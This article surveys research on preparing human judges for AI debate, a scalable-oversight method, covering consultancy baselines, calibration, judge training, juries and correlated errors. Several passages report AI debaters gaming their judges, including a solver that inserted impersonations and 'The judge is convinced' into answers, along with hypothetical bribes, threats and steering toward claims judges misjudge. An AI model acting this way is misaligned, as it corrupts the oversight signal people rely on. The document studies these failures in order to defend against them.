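# Training and feedback for human judges in AI debate experiments

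## What a debate judge does and how a judge can be prepared

Debate is one proposed approach to scalable oversight, the problem of keeping human supervision of AI reliable when people can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge, who knows less than either, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The method fails if a dishonest debater can fool the judge. Researchers have therefore tried to make judges harder to fool by explaining common tricks to them, running practice debates and revealing the correct answer afterwards, or letting them judge many debates.

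### The game and its verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original game. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can follow each step once a debater has raised it. The debate does not have to cover everything about Bali. If both debaters are skilled, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so a single short exchange is some evidence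 of how other exchanges would have gone.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching two ideal opponents debate. (PSPACE is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.) The same judge checking a single expert's proof can settle only problems in the class NP.

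The analogy replaces the judge with a fixed checking procedure, but people are not fixed procedures. A human judge may fail to recognise a refutation, and then it doesn't help the debater who made it. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They list teaching and practice among the possible remedies.

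The judge's verdict is also the reward that trains the debaters. A learning algorithm adjusts them to do more of whatever won. Human judging is slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expect developers to train another model to predict human verdicts and to let it decide most debates. A habit of the human judges can then pass into the predictor and from there into the debaters.

Systematic errors by a judge do more damage than random ones, which add noise to the training signal but don't consistently favor any particular behavior. If judges tend to believe whichever debater quotes more, for example, debaters that pad their arguments with quotations will win more often, and training will teach them to pad whether or not their answer is right. This is judge hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats as the default outcome of training with debate unless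 designers restrict the debaters.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether a second debater helps, researchers need a condition without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge still sees two possible answers but deals with a single expert, whom the experimenters assign to the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who trusts every consultant, or distrusts every consultant, will be right about half the time. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, to keep the amount of material equal in both conditions.

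Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound true. The comparison is harsh, partly because a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares procedures in terms of training, according to which gives a weaker judge the better reward label for a stronger model's answer.

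Debate and consultancy also require different skills from a judge. In a debate, the opposing debater has a motive to point out flaws in an argument, whereas a judge in consultancy has to suspect a flaw and then ask about it. Practice in one may therefore not carry over to the other.

### The hidden-passage task

An experiment on judging needs questions whose answers the experimenters already know, and debaters who are better able than the judge to answer them. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for superior intelligence.

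Most experiments with human judges use reading questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). About three quarters of the questions concern fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. The question writers read each text in full. Other readers then tried the questions, either with unlimited time or with 45 seconds per question. A question counts as hard if most readers with the 45-second limit got it wrong. The readers with unlimited time also marked the most tempting wrong option. Debate experiments usually take hard questions and keep only the right answer and that wrong option, so a blind guess succeeds half the time.

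In the hidden-passage task, the debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments, and whatever quotations the debaters choose to reveal. Software checks the quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), it compares each one with the text, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marks it as verified or unverified. Verified quotations are the only thing a judge can take as certain. Michael and colleagues capped quotations at 250 characters per debater per turn, so each round can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

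Suppose a judge has to decide between two explanations of an event in a story. Venn, the keeper of a fuelling station on a distant moon, refuses to let a relief ship unload. One debater argues that she suspects illness aboard and quotes the line "Four days of signals, and not one in the captain's own voice." The other argues that she is hiding stolen ore from inspectors and quotes "She counted the sacks twice and wrote down the smaller number." Both quotations are genuine, and a judge who has not read the story could use them to support either answer.

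The correct answer is illness. The line about the sacks reads differently beside the sentence that follows it in the story, "A split sack was no sack, by company rules," and the debater for illness can reveal that sentence in the next round. Suppose the debater for theft also claims that Venn never mentions sickness. No short quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, so the judge can only wait to see whether the opponent produces a counterexample. A judge who ends the debate too soon loses that protection. A lone consultant arguing for theft would have no opponent, and the judge would see the sentence about the split sack only by asking what came next.

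Some debate experiments on QuALITY let judges see the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the full text alongside the arguments. Judges with this access can improve by learning to skim, which is a different skill from weighing two cases.

### Why fiction, and why a known answer

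A judge might pick the right answer to a question about physics or history from memory and ignore the debate. Using fiction that the judge has never read almost entirely prevents this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can credit a gain in accuracy to the debate only if they control what judges already know.

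Using stories for debates has drawbacks. A judge who has heard one debate about a story knows some of its plot, so Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, allowed each judge only one question per story. This limit and other filters left Khan and colleagues with 200 questions for all their work with human judges. Practice on such stories uses up material needed for testing. Judges also have no prior convictions about fiction to overcome, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, so the task is a poor test of the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues.

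QuALITY also supplies an answer key, based on the majority vote of readers with unlimited time. The questions for which people will eventually want debate have no key. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that anyone who had one could train the AI on it directly. But without a key, nobcan score judges or tell them after a practice round that the dishonest debater won. Experimenters therefore have to train judges by correction on questions with known answers, in the hope that what judges learn carries over to questions without them.

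### Accuracy and calibration

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the answer key. In many experiments, judges also report how confident they are in each verdict. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the judge is right. For example, a judge who reports 80% confidence in each of 50 debates is well calibrated if 40 of the verdicts are right, but overconfident if only 30 (60%) are.

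A judge can be well calibrated and still judge badly. For example, a judge who tosses a coin every time and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration matters because developers could discard low-confidence verdicts or give them less weight in training. This protects the debaters' training only if the judge's mistakes tend to come with low confidence, because a wrong verdict given with 95% confidence would still be used.

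Judges also need a reason to report what they believe. A proper scoring rule gives them one by scoring their probabilities so that they do best, on average, when they report their true beliefs. Michael and colleagues used the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue the debate. Without that deduction, a report of 50% always scores −1. A judge who believes that one answer is 80% likely can expect an average score of about −0.72 by reporting 80%, −0.85 by reporting 60%, and −1.34 by reporting 99%. Exaggerating to 99% lowers the expected score more than understating to 60% because a confident mistake scores so badly.

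### Five ways to prepare a judge

Judges described as "trained" may have been prepared in several ways, often in combination. Irving and Askell asked separately how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify good judges, and whether training makes people better at judging. Experiments on human judges need a finer division into screening, instruction before the task, practice rounds, outcome feedback during the task, and accumulated experience.

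Screening means choosing judges by a test of ability. It can raise a group's average without improving anybody in it. If ten judges get 90% of debates right and ten others get 70%, the average is 80%. Dropping the weaker ten raises it to 90%. To show that screening works, researchers would compare the judges who passed with a random sample of all the candidates. They would need to use new questions, since some candidates pass the test by luck.

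Instruction before the task explains the rules of the debate and the tricks to expect, and gives advice such as treating a claim with no supporting quotation as unproven. To test its effect, researchers assign judges at random to either the instruction or neutral material of the same length, and both groups then judge the same debates. Without the neutral material, a difference between the groups might reflect the extra time and attention the instructed judges received.

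Practice rounds are complete debates that do not count towards the results, after which the judge learns the right answer. They let the judge get used to the format and find out about mistakes. Measuring these effects separately requires three groups, one that practises and sees the answers, one that practises on the same debates without seeing the answers, and one that does not practise. All three then judge new debates.

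With outcome feedback, judges continue to learn after each decision whether they were right, even in the debates that count. A fair test would withhold this feedback from a random half of the judges and then compare the two groups on a final set of debates where nobody receives it, since judges would eventually work without it. Judges who receive only outcome feedback learn that they were wrong but not why, and a judge who was right for a bad reason may come to trust that reason. The feedback can also affect judges' motivation. Parrish and colleagues showed workers their accuracy after every answer partly to keep them engaged.

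Accumulated experience is the number of debates a judge has judged, with or without feedback. Researchers cannot establish its effect from rising accuracy alone. Over several months, the debaters may improve or tire, the experimenters may change the questions or the rules, and weaker judges may drop out, which has the same effect as screening. A better test would give the same debates from late in the experiment to experienced judges and to newcomers from the same pool of recruits, and would track who had dropped out. If the experienced judges had received feedback throughout, as they did in Michael and colleagues' New York University experiment, their advantage could still come from the feedback instead of repetition.

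## The case for training judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made the early case for working on the judge. They argued that debate can make a person's reasoning better or worse, depending on how good it was to begin with.

### Debate as an amplifier

An honest debater can point out a bias to a judge who will then drop it and reach a conclusion that he or she would have missed alone. Debate similarly helps a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. But a judge who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it, and debaters trained on those verdicts will learn to do it more. Irving and Askell therefore call debate an amplifier, and they expect it to "work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below the threshold".

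If they are right, a modest gain in skill can matter a lot. Suppose two debaters, both playing as well as they can, face a judge who sides with the honest one 48% of the time. Lying wins 52% of those debates, so training pushes both debaters towards lying. If practice raises the judge's accuracy to 52%, training pushes them towards honesty. A gain from 70% to 74% would give a cleaner training signal but would not change which strategy wins more often. The relevant accuracy is against the best available liar, and it is probably lower than the accuracy judges reach in experiments with ordinary debaters.

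Irving and Askell warned that the threshold is "only intuition". The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below it.

The closest thing to a direct test used AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a smaller AI judge decided whether each solution was right. They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. During training, the weakened judge's verdicts held up much less well against the answer key than the stronger judge's, as the threshold argument would predict. But the experiment tested only two levels of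 judge ability, so it can't show whether there is a sharp threshold. When the researchers let the solver reply to the criticism, its accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge, so an extra round of debate partly made up for the weaker judge.

In another of their experiments, they rewarded the critic only for bringing the AI judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained directly to do so. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. A judge has to accept good arguments as well as resist bad ones, and a course that taught people only suspicion could make them worse at accepting good ones.

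### What Irving and Askell wanted to find out

Irving and Askell based their view that people can become better judges on research into forecasting. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals for years. Their success came from particular methods and habits of thought, and improved with careful practice. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still had a measurable effect one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. The analogy is encouraging but loose, since forecasters learn from events how they did and usually have no opponent trying to mislead them.

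"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" poses seven questions for social scientists and treats training as one of several ways to improve judging. The questions include how well untrained people judge and whether good judges can be identified, for example by comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people with more time to think. For training, the paper suggests practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping (drawing the structure of an argument as a diagram), and asks which works best. Other questions are what kinds of question people answer well, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and whether teams judge better than individuals.

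The most important question is whether skill in judging carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, doing well on practice questions is weak evidence that a judge can handle the new questions and arguments that a highly capable AI system would produce. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might.

There is some recent evidence that noticing a trick helps. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that judges who could identify which side had used manipulative rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for the other judges, but only 30% could identify it. (People who notice such things may simply be better judges to start with.)

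Language models could not yet hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. The debaters must be good at lying, because if the liars are clumsy, honesty will win and the judge will look better than he or she is. Researchers would therefore have to train the debaters before measuring the judges, and repeat both steps whenever they changed the task. The task also needs plausible false answers, some facts that the judge can check, and no giveaways such as a liar's tone of voice or slower replies.

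Irving and Askell had informally tried two debate tasks. In one, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, a single pixel from each debater. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. In the other task, people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson. In the first of these debates, the layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. For the second, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, Irving and Askell changed the rules to let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge chose correctly. Two debates are weak evidence, and the change they tested was to the rules, but they saw no reason in principle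 not to train judges too: "If judges in debate need training to perform well, we can provide that training."

### From trained people to an AI judge

Michael and colleagues said where the trained judges would fit. They proposed the following pipeline as future work after their New York University experiment:

1. Researchers collect hard questions from many subjects. Each has a known true answer, a plausible false one, and a full proof too long to fit into a debate.
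2. They recruit people who are skilled at judging but are not experts in those subjects.
3. They give these judges calibration training, and then continuous feedback on their verdicts.
4. The judges decide a wide variety of debates between AI systems, human experts, or both.
5. Developers train an AI judge on the results.
6. AI debaters practise against each other by reinforcement learning, with the AI judge deciding who wins.
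7. People go on judging debates on new subjects and by stronger debaters, and developers use these verdicts to correct the AI judge.

The judges have to be non-experts because the pipeline is meant for questions on which the debaters know more than any supervisor. This requirement gets harder to meet over time, since judges learn about a subject as they work on it. Judges also need to be skilled, because people differ in how well they judge. In the New York University debates, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, while 84% of all verdicts were right, though some of that difference is probably luck.

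Calibration training should help developers identify which verdicts to trust. Across the debates pooled for one analysis in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges got 61.3% of verdicts right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of all verdicts met that threshold. Better-calibrated judges might let developers keep more verdicts at the same accuracy.

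In step 5, the AI judge could learn to predict the known answers, the probabilities that human judges gave, or a mixture. Michael and colleagues point out a danger in using known answers. If the AI judge's underlying model was trained on the source material, it may answer from memory and ignore the debate, and then the debaters get no useful feedback on their arguments. Training on human verdicts may reduce this problem, though they were unsure that it would be enough. Human verdicts can also be used for questions without a known answer, provided that people judge those questions well. A model might also learn from judges' reasons. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a project to record these reasons alongside the dialogue and the evidence.

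Step 7 guards against judge hacking. As the debaters improve, they produce arguments unlike any the AI judge saw in training, so it imitates people less reliably just when the debaters have most to gain from its mistakes. The human judges therefore have to keep up with the debaters too. For this reason, Michael and colleagues want judges to train on questions where common biases or strong wrong beliefs would mislead them, and they thought further training could reduce some of the errors they had seen.

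### Why one human verdict counts many times

The main argument for training judges is that their verdicts are used to train AI judges, so better human judging affects many automated verdicts. If 50 trained judges give 100 verdicts each, and an AI judge trained on those 5,000 verdicts decides five million debates, there are a thousand automated verdicts for each human one.

Training judges helps mainly by removing mistakes that most judges share. Developers can average out random mistakes by collecting more verdicts, so training that only made judges more consistent would add little.

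Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere make a broader version of the argument in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that human judgments are critical at every stage of training AI systems to behave as people want, from choosing data to auditing the result, and that there has been strikingly little study of the psychology behind those judgments. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and throughput, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of verifying work that needs expertise. Training might help with bias and with reasoning about alternatives, but it is harder to see how it would settle a dispute over values or let one person read many more debates.

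AISI's own research agenda, *Cognitive Science* (2025), puts less emphasis on training judges. It shares the worry that systematic human error enters the training signal, but treats this as a problem of "mechanism design". It suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, pooling ratings and letting raters confer, and it calls for human trials of debate. The closest it comes to judge training is asking whether people can learn how much time a decision deserves.

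All of this assumes that human verdicts are worth copying, and recent results on that are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, while human judges reached 70.1%. An AI judge that copied those people faithfully might have done worse. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers used an off-the-shelf AI judge with no special training on human verdicts, and they think it is natural for development to proceed by using each generation of models to judge the next.

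A defender of human judges can reply that AI judges often know the facts beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of questions about science and technology correctly before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that chance could explain, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though the researchers had picked about half of them for a mistaken belief about the topic. People started with less knowledge and gained more from the debate, and the gain is what matters for questions that nobody has yet answered. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and an AI judge trained on verdicts of that quality would be poor. This is a reason to want better human judges, but it is not evidence that training produces them.

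Human judgment also contains information that current models lack. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions by AI agents and deceptive answers. Groups of three raters were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Always choosing the right answer when the two differed would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods they tested did this reliably. When raters saw Sonnet's suggestions, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The comparison was observational, but it suggests that judges with AI assistance may need practice in disagreeing with it.

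### The cost of training people

An obvious objection to training human judges is that it is slow and expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes current training methods as unstable, partly because human labels are expensive and people often supply them before the model has changed. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year, from first pilots to final results, to collect 413 debates and consultancies. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions.

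The main reply is that training a few human judges can affect a much larger number of automated verdicts. If each of the 50 judges in the example above trains for ten hours, the total is 500 hours, or about a third of a second for each of the five million automated verdicts. Even a much longer course would add little time per verdict.

Theory also suggests that each debate needs little of a judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can answer a question, a judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate transcript to decide it correctly. For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The result assumes a judge who never misreads a bit, whereas a person has to understand whole sentences. If a verdict depends on only a couple of dozen checks, one mistake could reverse it, so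 the money saved on reading would be well spent on training the judge to be more careful.

Training judges is less worthwhile if the skill does not last. Step 7 of the pipeline calls for new human verdicts, on questions the judges have not seen, as long as the debaters keep improving. Developers might pay once for a course that taught general habits, such as asking for the sentence after a quotation, and refresh it occasionally. If the course taught judges to recognise particular tricks, developers would have to pay again each time the debaters found a new one.

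## The case for changing the procedure instead of the judge

Some researchers accept that human judges will make mistakes and try to design a procedure that reaches the right verdict anyway, rather than retraining judges whenever debaters find a new trick. They propose panels of judges, rules that limit what a debater can gain from a judge's mistakes, and aids for the judge to use while reading.

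### Why a better judge can still lose

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) raised the possibility that a debater would find a "bug" in the human judge, as it might find one in the software that runs the debate. A debater might also bribe or threaten the judge, even with a threat it couldn't carry out, as long as the judge believed it. Training could produce such behavior without anyone designing it, because training rewards whatever wins.

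Something like this happened with an AI judge in the Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model that solved mathematics problems without facing a critic learned to put impersonations into its answers, along with comments such as "The judge is convinced". The researchers point out that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem. They saw less of this reward hacking when a second model argued against the solver, so they got better results without improving the judge.

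In their 2026 paper *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to this problem. In a recursive debate, a debater supports a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and the opponent disputes one of these. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to check, and the judge rules only on that claim. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They look to juries because people with different backgrounds are less likely to share the same errors. They also argue that accuracy on typical claims matters less than on the worst claims a debater can steer the dispute towards.

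Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 small claims, and training reduces the number the judge would get wrong from 50 to 10. The judge's error rate on a randomly chosen claim falls from 5% to 1%. But a dishonest debater that can steer every debate to one of those 10 claims will still win every time. This is the strongest argument against relying on training, because it holds even if training works very well. It assumes that the debater can find the remaining errors, which gets harder as they become rarer.

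### Professional judges make these errors too

Professional judges are a natural test of whether education and experience remove systematic errors. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave sitting judges three short reasoning questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. According to ABA Journal's *Judges They're Just Like Us*, only 15% of the judges got all three questions right and 31% got all three wrong. The judges scored below Harvard students and above University of Michigan students.

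The paper also covers experiments in which federal judges ruled on hypothetical cases, a task much closer to real verdicts than puzzles about prices are. According to Buck (2008), the judges showed three familiar biases. The first was anchoring, where a number somebody has just mentioned pulls a person's own estimate towards it. The second was representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. The third was hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable once it is known. A dishonest debater could use the first two directly, for instance by quoting an irrelevant figure early or by telling a story that fits a stereotype.

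Guthrie and Wistrich describe snap judgments as surprisingly accurate but sometimes misleading. They and Rachlinski recommend reforms such as checklists and structured decisions, which make a judge consider each relevant factor before ruling. In a hidden-passage debate, the judge might use a similar form to record whether a verified quotation supports each claim, what follows the quotation in the story, and which objections remain unanswered.

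The study shows that years of legal work do not remove these biases. It is weaker evidence about whether training aimed at them would work, because legal education does not focus on resisting anchoring, and judges seldom find out for certain afterwards who was telling the truth. Practice debates with known answers would give judges that feedback.

### Rules and aids

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for the case where judges make few errors but nobody knows where. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions, limited to a small share of all questions, such as 1%. Whenever one of them comes up in the debate, he may replace the human's answer with any other. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when some argument for the claim would survive errors on any 1% of questions.

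This protects the verdict without anyone having to find the judge's errors, but it also makes some true claims impossible to defend. If a claim depends on a few specialised answers, Bob can reject all of them and stay within the limit. The 1% is also hard to define. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of the strange questions that trained debaters would ask. Without an answer key, researchers would have to estimate the error rate by giving a sample of questions to teams with more time and expertise.

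Other rules deal with particular problems. In human debates that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran in 2020, debaters could win by using ambiguous language and shifting its meaning when challenged. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that has not seen the later arguments, so a shift in meaning shows up as a contradiction. AISI notes that later human experiments have not used this rule and that human debaters cannot fully reproduce it, since nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. A simpler rule would require a minimum number of rounds to keep judges from stopping too soon, which was a central cause of error for Michael and colleagues' judges.

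Aids help the judge read without changing the rules. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a third AI that would flag claims likely to exploit human biases. One experiment gives some reason for caution about such tools. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw an AI model's answer and could check it online. Half also received questions from the same model to guide their research. The guidance didn't help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

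In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions with help from a chatbot. Those who also saw a short AI-written argument for each option got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the chatbot alone. Neither experiment used a debate of several rounds, so the results are evidence against simple aids but provide little evidence about debate itself.

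### What Carro and colleagues found

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people as well as single judges. They recruited about 690 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 507. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In a pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and held back an existing market, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

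Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, judges questioned a single copy. Each participant took part in only one session, and chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after it. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

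| Condition | What the percentages count | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | Individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | Individual judges | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | Individual judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
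| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | Individual judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate with majority voting | Groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate with confidence-weighted voting | Groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains from plain debate and the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In plain debate, 20.7% of judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4.3% switched the other way. In consultancy, 20.0% switched to the right statement and 22.5% to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The debate group's accuracy started ten points below the consultancy group's, which left it more room to improve, and finished only nine points above it. Accuracy among judges who began with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement.

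After groups of two to four people discussed their verdicts for three to ten minutes, their accuracy was practically the same, but their average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. If developers gave confident verdicts more weight in training, discussion would be slightly harmful.

The voting figures need more care because they count groups instead of people. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and worked out what each group would have decided had it voted. Confidence-weighted voting, which counts a judge more when they are surer of an answer, was right in 47 groups, only two more than a simple majority.

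Counting groups also makes the gain from debate look larger. Among the 216 individuals, 19.9% switched to the right statement and 6.9% to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 percentage points, but the majority verdicts gained 19 points. Arithmetic alone would produce roughly this difference. If three judges err independently, their majority is right about 43% of the time when each judge is right 45% of the time, and about 62% of the time when each is right 58% of the time. A fairer estimate is therefore that majority voting adds about four points to an individual judge's accuracy after the debate, which is useful but would take three times as many judges.

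The study also doesn't test juries against judge hacking. The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended, so the debaters couldn't choose the claims that people judge least accurately, and nobody had trained them to exploit these judges. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Why voting fails when judges share an error

The idea behind a jury goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more accurate than any one of them, and larger panels are more accurate still. If each judge is wrong in 30% of debates and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is wrong in about 22% of debates, and a majority vote of seven in about 13%. But if the same debates fool every judge, the majority is still wrong in 30% of all debates, however many judges there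 are.

A panel can even do worse than a single judge on a particular question. If 70% of people share a misconception about it, a single judge has a 70% chance of being wrong, while a majority vote of seven judges has an 87% chance.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, gives a formula for panels whose errors are partly correlated. For *K* judges who each err at rate *e*, with an average correlation *r* between their errors, the variance of the panel's error is *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]/*K*. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of judges when *r* is 0, and is the same as a single judge's when *r* is 1. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two independent ones. The best panel of three in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best AI judge beat the panel, because weaker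 judges who made the same mistakes as each other diluted its vote.

Carro and colleagues found the same problem in AI panels built from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which they instructed to hold a false belief. Panels of seven copies were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, and forcing a panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In these uniform panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven drawn from several models, with different assigned personalities, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. It is unclear whether the models or the personalities explain the difference, and the researchers did not test voting in diverse panels.

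People differ from each other more than copies of one model do, so their errors should be less correlated. But a debater who trains against a panel gains nothing by fooling one member, so training will favor tricks that fool a majority by exploiting biases most people share. More generally, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

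In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, a unanimous vote to convict traditionally led to acquittal. *When Consensus Acquits* treats the rule as a safeguard for courts at risk of capture, where agreement can be a sign that the judges are no longer independent. Designers of debate panels could borrow the idea by sending unanimous verdicts on hard questions to a second panel with a different background.

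### Strong beliefs, and one debate per person

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, covered a topic on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. The advantage of debate was 15 points for mainstream judges. For skeptical judges it was only about 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

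The danger of a single adviser was clearest when mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of these judges kept the right answer. They did not lack knowledge, and an opponent to challenge the consultant might have protected many of them. This supports changing the procedure, at least where the alternative is leaving a judge alone with a persuasive expert.

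The two studies also differ in how often each person judged. Carro and colleagues gave each person one session to prevent carry-over. A judge who has just been fooled may distrust the next debater for no good reason, and a judge who has read one debate on fusion starts the next one knowing more about fusion. Limiting each person to one session keeps the verdicts independent and makes the comparison between debate and consultancy cleaner.

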